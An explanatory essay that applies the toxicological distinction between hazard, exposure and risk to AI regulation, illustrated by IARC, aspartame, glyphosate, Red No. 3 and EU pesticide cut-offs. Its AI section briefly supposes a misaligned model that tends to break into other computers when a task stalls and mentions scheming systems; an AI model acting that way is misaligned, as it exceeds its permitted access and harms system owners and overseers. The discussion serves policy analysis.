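# Hazard and risk: the distinction from chemical regulation applied to AI models

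## Hazard, exposure and risk

Toxicologists distinguish a substance's hazard from its risk. A hazard is a built-in capacity to cause harm under some conditions, whether or not those conditions occur. Exposure is how much contact people or the environment have with a hazard, for how long and by what route. Risk is the probability and severity of harm, given the hazard and the exposure. A drum of cyanide is a serious hazard, but the risk to the neighbours is small while the drum stays sealed.

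Chemical laws differ over whether hazard or risk triggers a restriction, and lawmakers now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. Some AI rules apply to a trained model because of its capabilities, while others apply to a particular use, such as sorting job applications. The choice is hardest where a model may have learned goals its developers never intended. It isn't obvious whether such a goal is like a molecule's toxicity, which is present wherever the molecule is, or arises only in certain settings.

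Potency is how much harm a given amount of exposure causes. *The codification of hazard* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2021) counts it as part of the degree of hazard, along with severity. Reddened skin is less severe than cancer, and a chemical that does damage at micrograms per kilogram of body weight is more potent than one that needs grams. The paper quotes EU guidance that the doses needed to cause tumours in animals differ by up to a factor of a billion. Knowing that a substance is a carcinogen therefore tells us very little about how much of it a person could safely be exposed to.

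### From Paracelsus to the four steps

Paracelsus, a sixteenth-century Swiss physician, held that everything is a poison and only the dose makes something not a poison. Toxicologists still work from that principle. Marx-Stoelting, Ritz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards*, a position paper from a meeting of experts in Berlin, write that all substances can be hazardous. Whether harm follows depends on the dose, which in turn depends on the route, timing and duration of contact and on how the body absorbs and clears the chemical.

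The procedure that regulators built on this principle dates from 1983. Congress had ordered a study of how federal agencies judge chemicals, after bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. A committee of the US National Research Council responded with the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which many in the field call the "Red Book". The committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

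1. Hazard identification: the assessor determines whether a chemical causes a particular health effect. Studies of exposed people are the most convincing evidence but are scarce, so most findings rest on animal experiments, with cell tests and likeness to known toxic molecules as support.
2. Dose-response assessment: the assessor works out how the probability of the effect changes with the size of the dose. This usually means extrapolating from high doses in rats or mice to low doses in people.
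3. Exposure assessment: the assessor measures or estimates how much of the chemical reaches people, how often and for how long.
4. Risk characterization: the assessor combines the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of harm, with its uncertainties.

The committee illustrated exposure with a solvent that gives off toxic vapour. Someone may use the same solvent outdoors or in a small, badly ventilated room, where the vapour becomes far more concentrated.

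The committee treated deciding what to do about the result as a separate activity, risk management, in which officials weigh the estimate against costs, engineering and politics. According to the National Academies' chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, an assessment may stop at hazard identification if no harm is found, or if an agency chooses to regulate without further analysis "for reasons of policy or statutory mandate". The document that made risk assessment standard therefore allowed for laws that act on hazard alone.

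### The reference dose and the hazard quotient

For most toxic effects other than cancer, regulators assume that the body can repair and compensate up to a threshold dose, and that damage appears only above it. *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a background paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, sets out how to calculate a reference dose from that assumption.

The assessor picks the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose, assuming that preventing it prevents the others too. The starting point is the highest tested dose at which that effect did not appear, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). The assessor then divides this dose by uncertainty factors, normally ten for each gap in the evidence. One factor covers the step from animals to people, and another covers differences among people. Another factor of ten applies if the study ran for much less than a lifetime,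 and another if the assessor must start from a harmful dose because no tested dose was harmless. EPA also allows a "modifying factor" for professional judgment, with a default value of 1.

reference dose = NOAEL ÷ (uncertainty factors × modifying factor)

The result is a daily dose that people, sensitive groups included, could probably take in for a lifetime without appreciable risk. EPA can also start from a dose it derives by fitting a curve to the data, as EPA's *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet* (2023) notes for one family of industrial chemicals. To judge a real situation, assessors divide the estimated exposure by the reference dose, which gives the hazard quotient:

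hazard quotient = exposure ÷ reference dose

In a hypothetical study, rats that swallow a solvent for two years show no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and liver damage at the next dose up. The study is long but the subjects are animals, so the assessor applies two factors of ten. Dividing 10 by 100 gives a reference dose of 0.1 mg/kg a day, or 7 milligrams for an adult who weighs 70 kilograms. People in a nearby town take in 0.02 mg/kg a day through their drinking water, so their hazard quotient is 0.2. Workers at the plant take in 0.3 mg/kg a day, so theirs is 3. The hazard is the same for both groups, but the workers' higher exposure puts their quotient above 1.

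Suppose the rat study had lasted 90 days instead of two years. The assessor would apply another factor of ten, which would lower the reference dose to 0.01 and raise the town's quotient from 0.2 to 2. The solvent and the water would be the same, but the assessor would be more cautious because less is known about the solvent.

EPA points out that a study with few animals is less likely to detect effects at low doses, so a small study can produce a higher no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), and therefore a laxer limit, than a larger one would.

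The name "hazard quotient" is a little misleading, because the number compares an exposure with a benchmark and so belongs on the risk side of the distinction. It is also not a probability, so a quotient of 3 doesn't mean three times the chance of harm. EPA describes the reference dose as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten and warns against treating every dose below it as safe or every dose above it as harmful. In EPA's own hypothetical case, exposure exceeds the reference dose by more than half. The official in charge must then examine the data closely and weigh the benefits of the use, but the excess doesn't by itself require a ban.

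### Substances with no safe threshold

All of this depends on a threshold, and regulators assume that some carcinogens have none. They do so because a few molecular events in a single cell may be enough to start uncontrolled growth, whereas a liver fails only after losing a great many cells. If so, every dose carries some probability of cancer, however small, and repeatedly dividing the dose by ten cannot reduce that probability to zero.

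Experiments can't easily settle whether the assumption is right. As of 1983, the largest animal study on record had used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised tumour rates by 1%, while agencies often worry about risks as low as 1 in 100,000. Assessors have to rely on a mathematical curve below the tested range. The National Research Council's committee showed that several curves, including one with a threshold, can fit the same mouse data about equally well but diverge widely at low doses.

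Marx-Stoelting and colleagues question this assumption, arguing that evidence for thresholds is accumulating even for chemicals that damage DNA. They also argue that regulators can manage without a threshold by limiting exposure until the estimated probability of harm is low enough to accept. Doe and colleagues argue that sorting chemicals into only two groups, "hazardous" and "not hazardous", makes scientific sense only if no one can identify an exposure that does no harm. Otherwise the sorting discards information about potency that the regulator already has. One of the paper's ten authors worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta, which has a stake in the matter, but this claim seems right regardless. How much a law loses by ignoring exposure therefore depends on whether a safe exposure exists and can be found.

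### Rules that act on hazard and rules that act on risk

A hazard-based rule imposes a restriction based on a hazard finding, without an estimate of actual exposure. The EU partly regulates biocides, such as disinfectants, this way. With some exceptions, officials refuse to approve an active substance classified as a known or presumed carcinogen.

A risk-based rule sets restrictions according to the harm estimated at expected exposure. Limits on contaminants in drinking water are typical. The regulator can start from the reference dose, subtract what people take in from food, and set the concentration allowed in water to match the remainder.

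An intermediate form is hazard-triggered assessment, in which a hazard finding creates a duty to assess and reduce risk, but not a ban. For example, REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to carry out set lists of hazard studies, as *A framework for chemical safety assessment incorporating new approach methodologies within REACH* describes. If a chemical made or imported in larger volumes is found to belong to certain hazard classes, the company must then estimate exposure and characterize the risk.

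The main argument for acting on hazard is that exposure data can take years to collect, and people continue to be exposed to the chemical in the meantime. *Conducting evaluations of evidence* defends this approach and cites California's rules on consumer products. State officials there can single out a product for action by showing a potential for exposure and for significant or widespread harm, without a formal risk assessment.

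Critics of regulating by hazard alone argue that hazard is not enough to judge whether a restriction is proportionate. Marx-Stoelting and colleagues use ethanol as their example. If officials classified it as a carcinogen or a reproductive toxicant, EU law would bar it from disinfectants while people went on drinking it. In *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology*, Herzler, Marx-Stoelting and colleagues (2021) ask how anyone could decide whether titanium dioxide is safe in toothpaste or wall paint without looking at exposure. They describe it as carcinogenic when people inhale it as fine dust.

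Both sides have a point, and much of their disagreement is over whether the people exposed to a product or the people who would lose it should bear the harm when data are missing. A new use can also make a risk estimate outdated without affecting the hazard finding. A chemical that passed because people used it only briefly needs a new risk assessment when someone finds a use for it that lasts all day. General-purpose AI models raise this problem often because people constantly find new uses for them.

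### The same distinction in AI

An AI model is a trained network defined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An AI system is a deployed model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes much the same distinction and gives user interfaces and content filters as examples of what a system adds. The same model can run behind a chat window that returns only text, or inside an agent that runs commands on a company's servers.

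Four more terms describe what a model might do. Capability is what it can do when it tries or is made to try. Propensity is what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. Misalignment is a propensity to pursue goals that the model's developers or users did not intend and would reject. An affordance is an opportunity to act that the model's surroundings give it, such as tools, access or permissions. For example, a model might be able to break into other computers, tend to do so when a task stalls, and have an open network connection. If it lacked the skill, the tendency or the connection, the break-in would not happen.

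Capability and propensity need different measurements. On a standard capability test, the chance of success rises with ability relative to task difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) models propensities differently. Each task has a suitable range with a lower and an upper limit, so too much caution can harm performance, as can too little. The paper tested risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and the tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity predicted differences in performance.

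In follow-up work, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes a procedure for shifting a model along a propensity scale, from −3 to +3, by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives it. This is a complication because the prompt belongs to the system, yet changing it shifts a propensity that we would like to attribute to the model. Chemistry has no close counterpart, because rewriting the label on a bottle doesn't change the toxicity of its contents.

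The most obvious way to apply the toxicologists' terms to AI models is to treat capability and propensity as hazard and affordances as exposure, but the fit is imperfect. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an EU code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, gives this division some support. Its list of risk sources puts misalignment under propensities, and puts access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users under affordances and other sources. The number of users looks like exposure in the toxicologist's sense, because it counts the people in contact with the model. Access to tools extends both what the model can reach and what it can do, so it could count as either exposure or hazard. These items also have no common unit, so they can't be combined into an exposure figure to divide by a reference dose.

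AI researchers' usage doesn't settle what counts as a hazard. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes AI writers for often using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a hazard as an "event or activity" with the potential to cause harm. Under that definition, a file of weights on a disk is not a hazard, whatever the model would do if someone ran it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) stays closer to the chemical usage. It gives the notional equation risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability and illustrates it with a chemical plant whose owners can switch to less dangerous chemicals, build far from towns, or give the workers protective clothing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which is about how developers argue that a system is safe, raises the question of whether misalignment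 is a hazard only in a superintelligent system that schemes.

Capability corresponds fairly naturally to hazard and affordance to exposure, though tools are harder to place. Misalignment is also difficult to classify. If it stays with the weights through every change of prompt, tools and permissions, a law could sensibly apply to the model itself, much as a hazard-based rule applies to a molecule. If it depends on those surroundings, an inspector who examines only the weights could miss it, or could find it in a model whose actual uses never bring it out.

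## Aspartame and glyphosate: hazard verdicts and risk verdicts

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), publishes some of the best-known hazard verdicts in toxicology. Its panels of outside scientists meet for about eight days to review the evidence that an agent can cause cancer in people, and they assign the agent to a group. An agent may be a chemical, a virus, a food or an occupation such as painting. The panels don't estimate how likely cancer is at a given exposure. IARC made this clearer in 2019 by replacing "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" with "identification of carcinogenic hazards" in the title of its report series.

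### How IARC sorts agents

Under IARC's rules (IARC 2019), a panel grades studies of people, studies of animals, and mechanistic evidence about how the agent acts in the body, such as by damaging DNA. Human evidence is "sufficient" if the panel can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that something that accompanies the exposure, such as smoking, is the real cause. Human evidence is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the panel can't rule out those other explanations.

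The panel then combines the grades, usually as shown in the table below. The counts come from *IARC Monographs* (Pearce, Blair and colleagues, 2015), a defence of the agency by more than 120 scientists.

| Group | Label | Usual basis | Agents by early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people | 114 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence | 69 |
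| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three | 283 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else | 504 |

The words "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning here. "Strong" describes how well supported the mechanistic evidence is, not how potent the carcinogen is. If a panel is sure that an agent causes a few cancers, it places that agent in Group 1, above one that it only suspects of causing a great many.

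Processed meat joined tobacco in Group 1 in 2015, when an IARC panel found sufficient evidence that ham, sausages and similar products cause colorectal cancer. According to *Cancer* (2015), WHO's questions and answers on the finding, every 50 grams eaten daily raises the risk by about 18%. If 50 in 1,000 people who ate none would get the disease, about 59 in 1,000 would get it on 50 grams a day. WHO quotes an estimate of 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, against about 1 million from smoking. Dana Loomis, an IARC scientist, told Euronews (2015) that the risk from smoking was about ten times larger.

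Red meat is an even clearer case, because it may well be doing more harm than processed meat even though IARC put it one step lower, in Group 2A. IARC chose the lower group because the human evidence was limited, but if the link is causal, diets high in red meat could account for 50,000 cancer deaths a year, more than the estimate for processed meat.

IARC names hazards even where the risk looks low because many people may have small exposures and because exposure has not been measured in many populations. It holds that a hazard finding should lead to some protective action, but it leaves governments to choose whether to act on the finding directly, through a hazard-based rule, or to carry out a risk assessment first.

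### Aspartame

Aspartame is an artificial sweetener that manufacturers have used since the 1980s in diet drinks, chewing gum, yogurt, toothpaste and cough drops. In July 2023, IARC and the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, released their verdicts on it together. IARC put it in Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic. JECFA kept the existing acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An acceptable daily intake is the food-additive equivalent of a reference dose.

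IARC and JECFA's press release *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) converts this limit into cans of diet drink. A 70-kilogram adult may take in 40 × 70 = 2,800 milligrams a day. At 200 or 300 milligrams a can, the adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other foods. The limit scales with body weight, so a 20-kilogram child would reach it at 800 milligrams, or roughly 3 to 4 cans. Two 200-milligram cans a day would put the adult at 14% of the limit and the child at 50%, although IARC's classification is the same for both.

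The two verdicts are mostly compatible because they concern different questions, though newspaper readers could easily have seen a contradiction. Aspartame could cause cancer at some level of exposure and still be safe at 40 milligrams per kilogram.

Some of the conflict remains, however, because the two bodies also read the evidence differently. In IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame*, JECFA found no convincing evidence from animals or people that swallowing aspartame does harm. This comes close to denying the hazard, at least by that route, and is a stronger claim than saying that people consume too little to worry about. One of JECFA's reasons was that the gut breaks aspartame down completely into phenylalanine, aspartic acid and methanol, which common foods also release, so none of the sweetener itself reaches the bloodstream. When volunteers took doses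 up to the acceptable daily intake, their blood levels of these substances did not rise.

IARC's panel relied on three studies of liver cancer among people who drank artificially sweetened drinks. All three found a positive association, either overall or in important subgroups. None measured aspartame directly, but the panel accepted the drinks as a good proxy because of where and when the studies took place. JECFA counted the use of proxies as a weakness and saw no consistent link between aspartame and any one type of cancer.

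Both bodies had doubts about the animal studies that reported tumours. JECFA examined 12 feeding studies, found limitations in all of them, and noted that only those by Soffritti and colleagues had positive results. IARC's panel considered three studies that reported tumours in rats and mice. In two of them, the researchers exposed the animals before birth but did not adjust for litters. Pups from one litter share genes, so an inherited tendency to tumours could look like an effect of the sweetener. Partly for this reason, the panel graded the animal evidence as limited.

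IARC's rules would have put aspartame in Group 2A, with glyphosate and red meat, if the panel had graded the animal evidence as sufficient, and in Group 3 if it had graded the human evidence as inadequate. The Group 2B classification therefore depended on whether three studies of sweetened drinks made a causal link credible, and competent people disagree about such questions.

IARC and JECFA differed on aspartame even though they were in contact and had much the same studies to work with. IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024) reports that JECFA began its meeting two weeks after IARC's panel finished, and that three of JECFA's experts had attended the panel as observers. IARC uses only publicly available material, while JECFA may also consider unpublished studies that companies conduct for regulators. For aspartame, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had already made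 many of those studies public, so IARC could use them too. With glyphosate, access to studies became one of the main points of dispute.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is a widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 IARC classified it as probably carcinogenic (Group 2A). The panel found limited evidence that it causes cancer in people, from studies of a blood cancer called non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals.

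Three official reviews reached more reassuring conclusions over the next 18 months, and Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*, quote all three. The exact wording matters:

- In November 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate is "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".
- In May 2016 the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), which advises the UN on pesticides in food, found it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet".
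- In September 2016 the US agency EPA proposed to call it not likely to be carcinogenic at the doses that matter for human risk assessment.

JMPR's and IARC's conclusions could both be right. JMPR asked about traces in food, whereas IARC asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer at any exposure, including the exposure of people who spray it for a living.

EPA's proposal on glyphosate is harder to classify as a hazard verdict or a risk verdict. EPA's guidelines let it describe the same chemical as a likely carcinogen above a certain dose and an unlikely one below it, if some necessary step towards a tumour doesn't happen at low doses. The proposal therefore looks like a hazard finding but takes dose into account, which leaves some room for IARC to be right about higher doses.

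EFSA, however, directly contradicted IARC about hazard. It added that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen under EU rules. Those rules, set out in REACH Online's *Classification criteria for substances*, sort carcinogens by the strength and weight of the evidence, so they also produce hazard classes. The EU's guidance uses IARC's definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence, so the two bodies reached opposite answers to nearly the same question.

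One cause was the choice of studies. IARC's rule that evidence must be public excluded much of what manufacturers had submitted to regulators. Some IARC reviewers then criticized EFSA for relying too heavily on industry studies that outsiders couldn't read. Boobis and colleagues reply that the law requires manufacturers to supply these studies, that laboratories must follow set standards, and that regulators see all the raw data. This explains why so many of the studies come from industry and is a fair answer to the suggestion that they are worthless, but it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy, because scientists outside the agencies still couldn't check the results. Under IARC's rule, however, a panel may have to ignore a well-run study because its owner won't publish it.

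The two sides also interpreted the published human studies differently. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which prepared the EU's draft assessment, saw no consistent positive association, noted that the most powerful study had found no effect, and called IARC's reading precautionary. Defenders of IARC answered that "limited evidence" requires only a credible link that might still be due to chance, bias or confounding, and that the studies met this standard. More data might settle whether glyphosate causes lymphoma, but a panel would still have to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate before it stops calling a link credible.

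Finally, IARC and EFSA did answer partly different questions, but the difference was in the substance they judged, not in exposure. Farmers spray commercial products that combine glyphosate with other ingredients, such as detergents that help it spread over leaves. IARC's panel considered studies of these products as well as of the pure chemical, whereas the EU approves the active substance and national authorities then authorize each product. The German institute objected that studies of farm workers could not separate the effects of glyphosate from those of the other ingredients. If one of those ingredients caused the harm, IARC could be right about the products and EFSA about glyphosate itself. Similarly, when an AI system causes harm, the cause may lie in the model or in the prompts and tools around it.

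The hazard finding had legal weight because EU law bars most pesticides that officials classify as known or presumed carcinogens. The EU never classified glyphosate that way. In November 2023, after member states failed to reach a qualified majority for or against renewal, the European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval until December 2033.

IARC's methods were still drawing criticism in May 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an American legal advocacy group, argued that the precautionary principle leads IARC to systematically overstate cancer hazards, and that this harms regulation and litigation. The group also complained that people often misunderstand the difference between hazard and risk. Better public understanding would address the second complaint, but it would not show whether IARC overstates hazards.

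### The dispute over classifying by hazard alone

Boobis and colleagues made the fullest case against IARC's approach. The group of ten included a Syngenta employee and some of the scientists who later wrote *The codification of hazard*. Their main objection is that IARC's groups, and the EU categories that resemble them, ignore potency. The doses needed to cause cancer can differ by a factor of ten million between chemicals in the same category. Processed meat, for example, is in Group 1 with sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon. Boobis and colleagues ask whether people should therefore treat the two alike, either by avoiding the meat as strictly as the gas or by accepting both in moderation.

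The paper traces the problem to a mid-twentieth-century belief that chemicals divide neatly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. To identify carcinogens, toxicologists gave rats and mice the highest dose the animals could tolerate for most of their lives. About half of all chemicals tested this way, including natural ones, increased tumours. So did about 60% of the medicines tested, although regulators consider them safe for patients. Some of the tumours arise through processes that occur only in rodents, and others appear only when a large dose overwhelms the body's defences. Boobis and colleagues conclude that a positive result should lead to an investigation of dose and mechanism. They argue that officials often label the chemical a carcinogen and investigate no further, and that the warning stays in place even after a full assessment finds the use safe.

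The argument about rodents applies less to IARC than to the EU. IARC's rules let a panel discount a tumour if there is strong evidence that its mechanism doesn't operate in humans, and animal evidence alone normally puts an agent no higher than Group 2B. The EU's category of presumed carcinogens rests largely on animal evidence and can keep a pesticide off the market. The objection to ignoring potency does apply to IARC, which readily agrees that its groups don't measure potency.

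Pearce and colleagues published their defence in February 2015, before the glyphosate verdict and more than a year before the paper by Boobis and colleagues. Many of them had served on IARC panels, so they too had a stake. They were answering earlier critics who claimed that IARC's panels were biased towards finding carcinogens and that studies of human populations produce too many false alarms. They replied that a panel looks for the same result in several independent studies, with different designs and in different places, and checks it against animal and mechanistic evidence. The same bias is unlikely to affect all of these. They added that false negatives may be more common than false positives, because small studies, poor exposure records and short follow-up tend to hide a real effect.

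They also point to the counts in the table above. IARC reviews only agents that someone already suspects, yet it had placed fewer than one in five of them in Groups 1 and 2A. This is decent evidence against the charge that panels find nearly everything carcinogenic. It is weaker evidence that the verdicts are accurate, since Group 3 means only that a panel couldn't decide. By early 2015 IARC had judged only one agent "probably not carcinogenic", in a fifth group that it has since dropped.

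The two papers also differ on how to interpret the stability of IARC's classifications. Pearce and colleagues note that no later panel had ever reversed a Group 1 classification, and take this as a sign of reliability. Boobis and colleagues complain that IARC's warnings are never withdrawn. For the most part, though, their positions are compatible. Pearce and colleagues argue that IARC is good at recognizing carcinogens, while Boobis and colleagues argue that recognizing them is of little use without knowing the dose.

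Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* reports a direct exchange that followed in 2017. Loomis and colleagues at IARC accused Boobis and colleagues of confusing the scientific evaluation of a hazard with the social and political process of managing a risk. They wrote that insisting on a full risk assessment before acting against a carcinogen is "a political stance, not a scientific one". Boobis and colleagues answered that IARC's work had encouraged officials to go straight from hazard to restriction. They accepted that it might be useful for poorly tested chemicals and for habits such as diet, but not for substances that have plenty of data and need a regulator's approval. Food Packaging Forum notes that they didn't say who should decide when a chemical has enough data.

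Loomis and colleagues seem right that how much evidence to demand before acting is a political choice, so acting on hazard alone is too. If officials ban a useful product without considering exposure, the fault lies mainly with the law that requires it. Changing IARC's labels would not by itself change that law.

ChemSec, an environmental group that favours hazard-based rules, makes a further argument for them, also reported by Food Packaging Forum. It says that anyone can change the result of a risk assessment by changing the data that go into it, and that companies can delay a decision by calling for more data. Both points are fair, but the glyphosate case shows that changing the data can change a hazard finding too. IARC and EFSA began with different sets of studies and disagreed about the hazard itself, before any question of exposure. Under a hazard-based rule, officials don't have to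 argue about exposure, but the hazard finding matters more because a ban may depend on it. Regulators still have to settle whose finding counts, whether unpublished studies are admissible, and whether the finding concerns the pure substance or the product people use. Legislators would have to settle the same questions for a law that restricted AI models found to be misaligned.

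## Bans triggered by hazard: Red No. 3 and EU pesticides

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned Red No. 3, a food dye that it considered safe to eat. It did so under the Delaney Clause of US food law, which bars an additive once the FDA finds that it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress applied the clause to food additives in 1958 and to colour additives in 1960. The EU's 2009 pesticide law also bans substances because of their hazard class, but it has exceptions that depend partly on exposure.

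### The Delaney Clause

Apart from this clause, US law on colour additives is risk-based. FDA explained the two standards in its order on Red No. 3 (Federal Register, 2025). Under the risk-based standard, the agency may approve a colour only if there is a reasonable certainty that the intended use will do no harm. It must consider how much of the colour people will probably consume, the cumulative effect of related substances in the diet, and the safety factors that experts use when they apply animal results to people.

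The Delaney Clause overrides that assessment. A colour that people swallow counts as unsafe if FDA finds that it causes cancer in people or animals that ingest it, or if other appropriate tests show that it causes cancer. The dose and the probability of cancer in consumers make no difference.

In the 1980s FDA tried to read an exception for trivial risks into the clause. It wanted to keep allowing two cosmetic dyes: Orange No. 17, whose lifetime cancer risk it put at no more than 1 in 19 billion, and Red No. 19, at no more than 1 in 9 million. If every American used Orange No. 17 for life, the expected number of cancers would be about 0.02. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled against FDA, holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". Another appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), over pesticides that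 the law then treated as food additives. In 1996 Congress moved pesticide residues from the clause to a risk-based standard, but it left the clause in place for other additives.

Some exposure to carcinogens is still legal because the clause covers additives but not their impurities. The Center for Research on Ingredient Safety at Michigan State University notes that an otherwise safe ingredient may contain a carcinogenic contaminant or residue. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 9, 2026* (2026), FDA refused that month to apply the clause to two solvents used to extract colour from annatto, paprika and turmeric, because any solvent left in the colouring would be an impurity. FDA still withdrew permission for those uses because manufacturers had abandoned them.

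In a separate decision announced the same day, FDA (2026) did apply the clause to the use of methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, in inks that mark fruit and vegetables. That ban takes effect on 11 January 2027. Brown (2026) reports in *FDA Revokes Some Methylene Chloride Use, But Decaf Decision Still Pending* that coffee companies may still use the solvent to remove caffeine while FDA considers another petition. The clause is rigid once FDA applies it, but FDA applies it to one authorization at a time, often only after a petition.

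### Red No. 3

Red No. 3, also called erythrosine, has been a legal food colour in the United States since 1907. The main evidence against it comes from two long feeding studies in rats, which Borzelleca and colleagues published together in 1987. Male rats on a diet containing up to 4% dye developed thyroid tumours. The dye did not cause cancer in female rats, or in mice, gerbils or dogs of either sex.

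FDA thinks the tumours arise through the hormones that control the thyroid. High doses of the dye raise thyroid-stimulating hormone levels in the blood of male rats. The hormone makes thyroid cells multiply, and the overgrown tissue can develop into tumours. Rodents are much more sensitive to such hormonal changes than people. Studies of people who took the dye have found no consistent change in their thyroid hormones, and there is no conclusive evidence that higher levels of thyroid-stimulating hormone cause thyroid cancer in people.

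In its public announcement, FDA (2025) stated that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans. In its formal order, the agency said only that the tumours were "of limited relevance to humans" and acknowledged that the exact mechanism is still unknown. That leaves some room for doubt, but the dye probably doesn't damage DNA directly, so even a cautious toxicologist would expect a threshold.

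FDA had the figures for an ordinary risk assessment. It estimated the highest exposure from food, supplements and medicines at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The highest dose that had no effect on the relevant hormones in male rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 143 times as much. Dividing that dose by the usual two factors of ten would give a reference dose of about 0.36. The hazard quotient at the highest exposure would be about 0.7, which is below 1 even before allowing for the lower sensitivity of the human thyroid.

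FDA concluded that Red No. 3 meets the general standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but still revoked the approvals "as a matter of law". The dye causes cancer in male rats, and the Delaney Clause doesn't require that an additive cause cancer in people.

Companies and others who opposed the ban tried several ways round this, and FDA's replies in the Federal Register show how little the clause lets it consider:

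- Some argued that the dye doesn't damage DNA. FDA agreed, but the clause makes no distinction between carcinogens that damage DNA and those that don't.
- One pointed to the many studies that had found no cancer. FDA replied that negative results in other animals cannot cancel a positive result in male rats.
- Another asked FDA to consider alternatives to revoking the approvals. FDA answered that it had no discretion to do so.

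FDA still had to decide whether the rat studies were sound enough to rely on. One commenter argued that the top dose was higher than the animals could tolerate, but FDA found that it had not shortened the rats' lives. FDA also refused a request for an advisory committee, saying that its finding had not required scientific judgment. That seems slightly overstated, since it had just defended the design of the studies. The clause removes the need to judge risk, but someone still has to judge the evidence of hazard, as in the dispute over glyphosate.

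The ban also came late. By 1990 FDA had concluded that Red No. 3 causes cancer in rats, and that year it ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in medicines applied to the skin. Those approvals were provisional, so FDA only had to let them lapse. It left in place the permanent approval for food and swallowed medicines, so for the next 35 years American companies could use the dye in sweets but not in lipstick. FDA acted only after the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, and more than 20 other petitioners asked it in 2022 to apply the clause.

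Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of swallowed medicines have until 18 January 2028. Products made with it before those dates can still be sold afterwards. FDA planned in April 2025 to ask food companies to stop sooner, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Aims to Phase Out Petroleum-Based Food Dyes From Food Supply* (2025).

Micro-Tracers briefly put the ban on hold by filing an objection. The company uses the dye in particles that show whether medicine is evenly mixed into animal feed, and it asked FDA to exempt this use or set a safe limit for it. The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations* reports that FDA replied that the revocation was a legal decision and wasn't based on the safety of any specific use. FDA rejected the objection and confirmed both dates.

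### The EU's cut-offs for pesticides

EU Regulation 1107/2009 governs the active substances in pesticides, the ingredients that kill or control the pest. Before the EU approves an active substance, officials check it against "cut-off criteria". The EU normally refuses a substance that fails them, however small the estimated risk. Separate cut-offs apply to persistent substances.

For three of the hazard classes, whether the cut-off applies depends on the EU's general system for classifying chemicals. These classes are carcinogens, mutagens (which cause heritable genetic damage) and reproductive toxicants (which impair fertility or harm the unborn child). Category 1A, for known hazards, and category 1B, for presumed hazards, both trigger the cut-off, but category 2, for suspected hazards, does not.

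A separate test applies to endocrine disruptors, which cause harm by interfering with hormones. Since November 2018, it has required officials to find a harmful effect, a hormonal mode of action, and a plausible link between the two.

| Hazard class | Approval possible if exposure is negligible? | Approval possible for a serious danger to plant health? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagen, 1A or 1B | No | No |
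| Carcinogen, 1A or 1B | Yes | Only 1B with a threshold |
| Reproductive toxicant, 1A or 1B | Yes | Only 1B |
| Endocrine disruptor | Yes | Yes |

The exception for negligible exposure is narrow. The product must be used in a closed system or in other conditions that exclude contact with people, and residues in food must not exceed a default limit, normally 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. For example, officials could approve an insecticide in carcinogen category 1B if it stayed inside sealed traps and left almost nothing on the crop, but not if farmers sprayed it, even if each farmer's dose were a thousandth of the dose that had no effect in animals.

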